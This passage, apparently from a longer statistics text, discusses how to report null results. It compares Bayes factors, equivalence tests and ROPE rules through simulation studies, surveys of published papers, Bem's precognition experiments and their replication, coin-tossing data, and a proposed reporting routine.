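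*Decisions about equivalence* (2023), a simulation study by Maximilian Linde and colleagues, compared three procedures for deciding whether two groups are equivalent: TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% interval, and the interval-null Bayes factor with a threshold of 3 or 10. With small samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule almost never declared equivalence, even when the groups were equivalent. The Bayes factor detected true equivalence far more often, and Linde and colleagues recommended that researchers rely on it more. But it also declared equivalence wrongly far more often. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and the default prior scale of 0.707, its false positive rate exceeded 60% at both thresholds.

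In the running example, with 985 trials and a range of 0.49 to 0.51, the interval-null BF01 exceeds 3 for every count from 459 to 526. Those counts include 524, which gives an observed rate about three times as far from one half as the edge of the range. The table shows how often a researcher with a threshold of 3 would declare the rate practically equal to one half.

| True rate | Chance of declaring a rate between 0.49 and 0.51 |
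|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% |
| 0.51 | 94% |
| 0.52 | 82% |
| 0.53 | 61% |
| 0.55 | 16% |

The rule separates 0.50 from 0.60 very well but hardly separates 0.50 from 0.52, because it compares the range with all rates outside it, and most of those are far from one half. If the true rate were drawn uniformly from the rates outside the range, the researcher would wrongly declare equivalence only about 5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.52, the error rate is 82%, but rates that close to one half are unusual under that distribution. The 82% figure is the relevant one if the researcher expects any departure from one half to be small. Otherwise, the 5% figure is.

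*re:Linde et al. (2021)* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) argues that the original comparison was unfair because the procedures had different error rates. Campbell and Gustafson repeated the simulation with 25,000 data sets for each of 1,836 combinations of true effect, sample size, margin and prior scale. The groups had 50 to 500 members and the margins ran from 0.1 to 0.3. They adjusted the Bayesian procedures so that each wrongly declared equivalence in at most 5% of cases in one version and 50% in another. They also added an "optimal" frequentist test, which declares equivalence whenever the observed difference is small enough and has more power than TOST in small samples.

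After this adjustment, the optimal test, Kruschke's rule and the Bayes factor had almost identical chances of detecting equivalence in nearly every case, and the prior scale no longer mattered. This is because, for a given sample size and margin, every procedure depends on the same two numbers, the difference between the sample means and the pooled standard deviation, and all of them declare equivalence for nearly the same values of these numbers. But keeping the error rate at 5% took large adjustments. The Bayes factor needed thresholds between 4 and 196, and Kruschke's rule needed intervals with a probability between 34% and 94%. With 100 people per group, a margin of 0.3 and a prior scale of 0.707, the threshold was 58 and the interval's probability was 91%.

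The same adjustment in the running example would raise the Bayes factor threshold from 3 to about 43, which only 492 or 493 successes could reach. The optimal test declares equivalence for the same two counts. Either method would then detect a rate of exactly one half about 5% of the time, so the Bayes factor's apparent success with small samples came from its lenient threshold. The 985 trials contain too little information for any method to tell 0.50 from 0.51.

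Campbell and Gustafson conclude that error rates are a poor reason to prefer one school of statistics over the other. They grant that if parameters really come from the prior, a threshold on the Bayes factor minimises the average loss from mistakes. With even prior odds, a threshold of 3 suits someone who thinks that wrongly declaring equivalence is three times as bad as missing it. In their view, the real difference is how the two schools treat sample size. A frequentist keeps the same error rate for 50 people and for 5,000, while a Bayesian with a fixed threshold lets it change.

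In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) answer that the matched results have little bearing on practice, because researchers use the methods with their typical thresholds. That is a fair description of what researchers do, but it strengthens the case against those thresholds. Someone who reads "BF01 above 3" as a finding of equivalence accepts a false positive rate that can exceed 60%, and probably doesn't know it. Campbell and Gustafson cite a precedent from sports medicine, where magnitude-based inference became popular before statisticians had worked out its error rates, and led many researchers to wrong conclusions.

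### Who sets the range

All of these methods need someone to say which differences are negligible, and the answer can decide the result. Liao and colleagues reanalyse 22 trials of beta-blockers, drugs that doctors gave to patients after a heart attack. They measure the effect on deaths by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is zero if the drugs make no difference. If effects up to 0.1 count as negligible, the data favour a larger effect by 36 to 1. If the limit is 0.2, the odds fall to 4.4 to 1. At 0.3, the data favour a negligible effect by 2.4 to 1. (Part of the change comes from the alternative, whose prior widens along with the range.)

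The figures don't show what the limits mean for patients. If 100 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug, an effect of 0.1 saves about 9 of them and an effect of 0.3 saves about 24. No cardiologist would call the second effect negligible, so the verdict based on a limit of 0.3 isn't useful. Similarly, a success rate of 0.51 may be as good as one half to a researcher who uses the process to assign patients to groups. But a gambler who could bet on it at even money would gain 2 cents on average for every dollar staked, and would object to a range that treats 0.51 as equivalent to one half.

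Some fields have standards that set the limits of the ROPE before anyone collects data. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) points to bioequivalence guidelines and to the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients. Where no standard exists, it recommends checking the result over several widths. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which applies a ROPE to programs that sort data into categories, agrees that no limits are uniquely correct. A passage from Kruschke's textbook, in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, adds that the exact limits often don't matter. If the posterior interval lies far from the null value, any sensible ROPE leads to rejecting that value, and if the interval is very narrow and covers the null value, any sensible ROPE leads to accepting it.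 In between, the width matters, and he suggests reporting the probability of the ROPE for a series of widths, as in the table for the 985 trials.

That table also shows why it matters when the researcher chooses the range. Someone who wanted to declare the process fair could look at the interval from 0.501 to 0.563 and then call anything within 0.065 of one half negligible. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, explain that too small a margin leaves the test with little power, while too large a margin makes a claim of equivalence meaningless. A critic can therefore reasonably ask when the researcher chose the range and how much a difference at its edge would matter, neither of which can be determined from the data.

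## Reporting null results when a claim is hard to test

A negligible range is easiest to set when a theory predicts an effect of a definite size. Claims that predict only a tiny effect, or an effect of no stated size, are hard to test. Their alternative hypothesis is vague, so a Bayes factor can favour the null because the alternative allowed for large effects that nobody expected. A small flaw in the procedure can also produce a deviation as large as the predicted effect.

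Suppose someone claims that people can guess the position of a hidden picture more often than chance. If the claimed success rate is 0.53 and people are only guessing, about 5,300 guesses give a 95% chance that the data will favour 0.5 over 0.53 by at least 10 to 1. If the claimed rate is 0.501, the same test needs about 4.7 million guesses, and any flaw that lets people guess right one extra time in a thousand will look exactly like the effect. If the claim doesn't specify a rate, no number of guesses can refute it. Researchers who report a null result for such a claim need to be unusually clear about what they tested, but surveys suggest that most of them aren't.

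### How researchers report Bayes factors now

Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, read 73 published psychology papers that used Bayes factors to test a null hypothesis. They looked for eight questionable practices and found at least one in 67 of the papers. The table lists the six most common practices.

| Practice | Papers (out of 73) |
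|---|---|
| No reason for the prior, or no prior at all | 51 |
| Evidence for one hypothesis with no mention of its rival | 44 |
| Flat statement that an effect exists or does not | 41 |
| Null or alternative hypothesis left unclear | 18 |
| Bayes factor treated as the odds that a hypothesis is true | 13 |
| Bayes factor treated as the size of an effect | 9 |

Twenty-seven papers did not report the prior, so readers could not tell what alternative the null had been compared with. Another 16 drew conclusions from Bayes factors too close to 1 to support them. One of these reported that two sets of responses were not associated, although its data slightly favoured an association, by 1.17 to 1.

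A later extension of the survey covered 167 articles. About 89% had at least one questionable practice, and only 26 articles mentioned checking how the result changed with the prior. Only 6 treated a Bayes factor near 1 as evidence of no effect, so it is unclear how common that mistake is. Both samples came from keyword searches, which may have missed many papers.

Wong and colleagues also asked 108 researchers to judge statements about three invented drug trials. For one drug, the data were 20 times as probable if the drug had an effect as if it had none. Twenty-two of the 35 psychologists and 23 of the 57 methodologists agreed that an effect was therefore 20 times as probable as no effect. That is true only with even prior odds, which the question did not mention. Eleven of the methodologists agreed that the result had "disproved the null hypothesis". These were people who had published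 on Bayes factors or used them, and fewer than one in five of those invited completed the survey.

One of the survey's standards was stricter than it needed to be. For another drug, BF01 was 10, and 95 of the 108 accepted the statement that there was evidence for the null. Wong and colleagues marked this wrong because the statement left out the alternative, though they admit that some readers may find this too demanding. The short form seems harmless in a paper that describes the alternative elsewhere, but it is misleading in the 27 papers that never did.

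A Bayes factor alone also doesn't show which effect sizes a study has ruled out. In an example from Wong and colleagues, a default test gives BF01 = 4 for both a study of 34 people with an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations and one of 738 people with an average effect of 0.07. The 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.48 in the small study and from about 0 to 0.14 in the large one, so only the large study rules out an effect of 0.3.

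Researchers who rely on p-values make similar mistakes. Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, examined 137 nonsignificant findings reported in abstracts from three psychology journals in 2015. In 72% of cases the researchers had concluded that the effect was absent, but fewer than 5% of the findings gave a BF01 above 10. This is largely because the samples were small. Larger samples went with larger Bayes factors for the null, with a rank correlation of 0.45, in a figure on the blog Bayesian Spectacles.

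In *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, Simonsohn (2019) looked at the ten then most recent empirical papers in *Psychological Science* that contained the phrase "Bayes factor" and reanalysed the data from three. He concluded that Bayes factors were leading researchers to mistake inconclusive findings for support for the null.

Readers can check a published null result themselves if they know the p-value and the sample size. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, revive an approximation by Jeffreys, which for p below 0.10 is roughly

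BF01 ≈ 3 × p × √n.

For the 985 trials, with p = 0.045, this gives 4.2, reasonably close to the exact 3.344. For larger p-values the full approximation is √n × exp(−z²/2), so a p-value of 0.5 gives a BF01 of about 2.5 with 10 observations, 8 with 100 and 25 with 1,000. Aust and colleagues found that the approximation matched default Bayes factors well in 704 published t tests, except in very small samples. But it assumes a wide prior that carries about as much information as one observation, so for a reader who expects a tiny effect, the result is too favourable to the null.

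### When an inconclusive result counts as a success

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments from published cancer research, including 15 effects originally reported as null. It counted a null result as replicated if neither the original study nor the replication was significant at the 5% level, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion. *Replication of null results* reanalyses the same 15 pairs of studies with two other methods. Only 4 pairs passed an equivalence test in both studies, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. With a normal alternative that had a standard deviation of 2, only 1 pair had a BF01 above 3 in both studies.

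Two of the 11 "successes" show how different such results can be. In experiments from a 2011 paper by Dawson and colleagues, the estimated effects were larger than 0.74 in both the original and the repeat, but the samples were too small for either to be significant. The data favoured an effect by only 1.1 to 1 and 1.8 to 1, which is little evidence either way. In experiments from a 2011 paper by Goetz and colleagues, the estimates were close to zero, the samples were larger, and BF01 was 5 in the original and 4.1 in the repeat. This is some evidence that there is no effect, though even this pair narrowly failed the equivalence test.

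Small studies are more likely to meet the significance rule. The table shows how often a pair of equal-sized two-group studies would meet each standard under the same normal model.

| Total sample per study | Neither significant, true effect 0 | Neither significant, true effect 0.5 | BF01 above 3 in both, true effect 0 | BF01 above 3 in both, true effect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 77% | 13% | 7% |
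| 20 | 90% | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| 50 | 90% | 33% | 67% | 11% |
| 200 | 90% | 0.3% | 85% | 0.1% |

With 10 animals per study, the significance rule confirms a null result 77% of the time even if the treatment shifts the outcome by half a standard deviation, so under this rule a team that wanted to confirm a null result would do best to run a tiny study. The Bayes factor standard is usually inconclusive for tiny studies, as it should be, but it still wrongly confirms a null result in 17% of pairs of 20-animal studies when the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. The equivalence test is stricter. With a margin of 0.74, no study with fewer than 20 animals can pass, because its 90% interval is too wide even when the estimate is zero.

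Only unreasonable settings would reproduce the original count of 11 successes. The equivalence test would need a margin of more than 2 standard deviations, which is far from a negligible effect, and the Bayes factor would need a prior with a standard deviation of almost 20, though nobody expects effects that large. The project had chosen its sample sizes to give each repeat at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate, which is a sensible plan for confirming an effect but not for confirming its absence.

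The two methods also disagreed about three effects from a 2012 paper by Lin and colleagues, with 514 observations in the original study and 1,153 in the replication. The data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with one inside the equivalence range. Reporting only that the null "failed" or "succeeded" would leave out one of these results.

### Extrasensory perception

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, as evidence that people can sense future events. Eight gave a significant result. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time (t = 2.51, p = .01).

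Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the experiments with a default Cauchy prior of scale 1. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for the effect, three gave substantial evidence for the null, and six gave evidence too weak to count. Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied that this prior gave too much probability to effects far larger than any such ability would produce. With a narrower prior and all the experiments combined, they reported odds of more than 10,000 to 1 for the effect.

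The prior makes only a modest difference to any one experiment. For Bem's first experiment, the normal-mean formula gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for an effect if the prior scale is 1, and 5.4 to 1 if it is 0.3. No normal prior centred on zero gives more than 5.6 to 1. But a difference of about 2.4 times in each of nine experiments becomes a difference of more than 2,000 times when an analyst multiplies the results. The dispute over the prior therefore became a dispute over whether Bem had overwhelming evidence.

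*A Test by Any Other Name* (Stern, 2016) comments on a later exchange about how to choose a default prior, which used Bem's study as an example. One side proposed setting the prior scale so that a true null would give BF01 above 1 in, say, 95% of studies. For a normal mean, that rule gives a scale of about 0.64 with 100 observations and 0.064 with 10,000. It avoids priors that are too wide for the study, but it also makes BF01 cross 1 exactly where p crosses 0.05. A researcher who then claims support for the null whenever BF01 is above 1 does so whenever the result isn't significant, which is the mistake Bayes factors were supposed to prevent. Stern generally prefers to report a posterior interval for the effect size.

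Prior odds matter as much as the prior on the effect. Heck, Boehm and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* with invented data in which 26 of 40 people guess correctly. BF01 is 0.35 against a believer's prior, spread evenly over rates from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.86 against a uniform prior on all rates. Someone who gives pure chance a prior probability of 0.9 ends up giving the effect a probability of 0.24 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who starts at a million to one against the ability and accepts Bem's 10,000 to 1 in its favour ends up at 100 to 1 against.

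The sceptic has another reason to discount the Bayes factor of 10,000 to 1, which is that it compares the ability only with pure chance. The results would also have been positive if the researchers had tried several measures and reported the ones that worked, or if the procedure had leaked information. A Bayes factor that leaves out these explanations cannot distinguish them from a real ability, and more experiments of the same kind would not help.

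A better experiment does help. In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a preregistered repeat of Bem's first experiment in several laboratories. A panel of believers and sceptics had agreed on the design, the data went to a public repository as they came in, and outside auditors checked the work. In about 37,800 guesses, participants were right 49.89% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 49.4% to 50.4%.

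| Alternative | BF01 |
|---|---|
| Bem's rate of about 0.531 | more than 10^30 |
| Any rate from 0.5 to 0.6 | 42 |
| Any rate from 0.5 to 0.51 | 4.2 |
| Any rate from 0.5 to 0.501 | 1.1 |

The data rule out anything like the ability that Bem reported. They barely distinguish an ability that adds one correct guess in a thousand from no ability at all, so a believer can always claim that the ability is that small. In most research such an effect would be negligible, but any genuine ability to sense the future, however slight, would contradict much of what physicists believe. When no range of effects is small enough to ignore, a report should give the largest effect that is plausible given the data, here a success rate of about 0.504. The case for exactly one half then rests on the absence of any known mechanism, which is a good argument but is separate from the evidence of the 37,800 guesses.

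### Coins that are fair in one way and not in another

František Bartoš and his colleagues tossed coins 350,757 times and found that they landed on the starting side 50.8% of the time. They also used the tosses to test a second kind of fairness, whether a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. The estimated probability of heads was 0.500, with a 95% interval from 0.498 to 0.502, and BF01 was about 5.5.

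The two results are compatible. A coin that starts heads up lands heads with a probability of about 0.508, and one that starts tails up with a probability of about 0.492. If the starting side is random, the overall probability of heads is exactly one half, whatever the size of the bias. A symmetry like this makes an exact null believable before there are any data.

The BF01 of 5.5 looks small for 350,757 tosses because the alternative, centred on one half with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, predicts almost the same results as the null. With that many tosses, the BF01 against this alternative can't exceed about 6. Against a uniform alternative, an exactly even split would give about 470, but that number is less informative because nobody thinks that ordinary coins land heads 20% or 90% of the time. A researcher who cares about small biases should report the 5.5.

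Suppose someone had decided before the tosses to treat any rate between 0.49 and 0.51 as one half. The same-side rate would then count as practically fair, because its interval, from 0.506 to 0.509, lies inside that range. It is still not exactly one half, and a gambler who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would win about $15 on average. Even with a third of a million observations, "the coin is fair" is too vague to report, because it could mean either exactly fair or close enough to fair.

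Small biases are also hard to detect in small samples. Aust and colleagues compare explanations for five heads in a row. The run favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by 32 to 1. It favours a slight same-side bias, with a tosser who always starts with heads up, over a fair coin by only 1.17 to 1.

### A reporting routine

These cases suggest a routine for reporting a null result. The first four steps come before the data.

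1. Name the claim. It may be that the parameter has exactly the null value, or that any difference is too small to matter.
2. State both hypotheses in full, including the shape and scale of the alternative's prior, and give a reason for the scale. Choose a few other scales that a reasonable critic might prefer.
3. Fix the negligible range and give a reason for its limits. If no range is defensible, state this and plan to report the largest effect that remains plausible.
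4. Choose a sample size that could support the null if it is true. Estimate how large a systematic error the procedure could produce, because more data will not remove it.
5. Report the value of BF01, its direction and the alternative it refers to, then repeat it for the other scales.
6. Show the support curve or the posterior distribution, with an interval.
7. Give a verdict on the claim from step 1, which may be "undecided". Keep the verdict on an exact value separate from the verdict on a negligible range.

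In the running example, a careless report would be: "A Bayesian test supported the null hypothesis (BF01 = 3.34), so the success rate did not differ from chance." It leaves out the alternative, treats evidence as proof, and gives no idea of which other rates are possible. Suppose instead that the researchers had planned 985 trials and fixed a range of 0.49 to 0.51 beforehand because a difference of one percentage point would not affect how they use the process. They could write:

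> The process succeeded in 524 of 985 planned trials (53.2%). We asked whether its success rate is exactly one half and whether it is practically equal to one half, which we had defined in advance as a rate between 0.49 and 0.51. Our alternative to a rate of exactly 0.5 was a uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1, because we had no earlier results to narrow it. The data were 3.3 times as probable under a rate of 0.5 as under this alternative (BF01 = 3.34). BF01 fell to 1.67 when the alternative covered only rates from 0.25 to 0.75, and to 0.38, which favours the alternative, when it covered only rates from 0.45 to 0.55. The support curve peaks at 0.532, a rate we had not predicted, and the data were 7.5 times as probable under that rate as under 0.5. With the uniform prior, the 95% credible interval is 0.501 to 0.563, and the probability that the rate lies between 0.49 and 0.51 rose from 0.02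 to 0.08. We leave both questions undecided. The data are strong evidence against rates below 0.47 or above 0.60.

The paragraph is about 180 words long and the curve would need a small figure, which most journals have room for. The researchers can put the formulas and the full table of priors in a supplement, but the alternatives should stay in the main text because the verdict depends on them. The paragraph gives no posterior probability for exactly one half, but a reader can calculate it from BF01 and their own prior probability. They would need a prior of about 0.85 to reach a posterior of 0.95.

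With a larger study of 9,600 evenly split trials, the 95% interval would fit inside the range, and the researchers could report that the rate is practically equal to one half. They could also report that the data favour exactly one half over both alternatives, with a BF01 of about 78 against the uniform alternative and 7.8 against rates from 0.45 to 0.55. They still could not report that the rate is exactly one half rather than 0.501, because the data would favour 0.5 over 0.501 by only 1.02 to 1.

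The same two questions sort the other cases, taking 0.49 to 0.51 as the negligible range throughout.

| Data | Exactly one half? | Between 0.49 and 0.51? |
|---|---|---|
| 524 successes in 985 trials | Undecided | Undecided |
| Coins landing heads | Favoured over small biases, about 5.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Coins landing on the starting side | No | Yes |
| The 2023 repeat of Bem's experiment | Favoured over Bem's rate, but not over 0.501 | Yes, but a tiny effect would still matter |

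### How the routine compares with current guidance

Most of these steps appear in existing guidelines. In his 2021 Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines, John Kruschke asks researchers to explain the model, justify the prior, describe the computation, summarise the posterior, and state any decision rule, including the limits of a ROPE. He also asks them to analyse how the conclusions change with the prior and to provide enough material for others to reproduce the work. The guidelines cover Bayesian analysis in general, so they don't focus on the difference between an exact null and a negligible effect.

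Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, give more specific advice about null results and supply a checklist. They want researchers to fix priors and equivalence margins in advance, even when using a default prior. They warn of "reverse p-hacking", adjusting an analysis until an effect disappears, and "B-hacking", adjusting the prior until the Bayes factor gives the desired result. They ask researchers who did not fix a margin or prior beforehand to report results over a range of plausible ones.

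Their model sentence for a Bayes factor names the default prior, gives the value as 3.21 in favour of an effect, labels it "moderate evidence", and explains that the data were about three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The full priors go in the supplement. This is much better than the reporting in most of the surveyed papers, but it would not be enough for the 985 trials. A sentence of that form would report moderate evidence for one half, and readers would have to open the supplement to learn that a narrower prior reverses the result. Under the routine above, the reversal is reported in the main text.

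Schubert and colleagues also advise on studies that collect data until the Bayes factor reaches a threshold. Researchers should report the thresholds, the smallest sample at which they could stop, how often they checked the Bayes factor, and a plot of it as the data came in. They can accept the null only if the Bayes factor reached the threshold for it. If the money ran out before it reached either threshold, they should report the Bayes factor they had and call the result undecided. This is important for hard-to-test claims, because evidence for a true null builds up slowly and many such studies will run out of money.

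*Replication of null results* recommends using both an equivalence test and a Bayes factor, with a check on the settings of each, because they answer different questions. For a single pair of studies, it advises against turning either into a yes-or-no verdict, since p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 mean much the same thing. This is good advice for describing the evidence, but readers still need to know which claim the researchers are making. Researchers can avoid claiming too much by including "undecided" as a possible verdict.

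The main difference between guidelines and common practice is that guidelines recommend testing for negligible effects whatever the p-value. Many researchers run an equivalence test only after a nonsignificant result, and Schubert and colleagues warn that this applies different standards to different findings. A larger version of the reading-app example from Patra and Jha shows what this practice can miss. In a nationwide trial with 10,000 pupils in each group, the app raises scores by 0.03 standard deviations, with p = 0.034. With a prior scale of 0.5, BF01 is about 3.7 in favour of exactly no effect. A researcher who used only the p-value would report that the app works, while one who used only the Bayes factor would report that it does nothing. The 90% interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.053, far below the gain of 0.2 that the school district required. The most useful report is that the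 app probably raises scores by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, which is too little to pay for.
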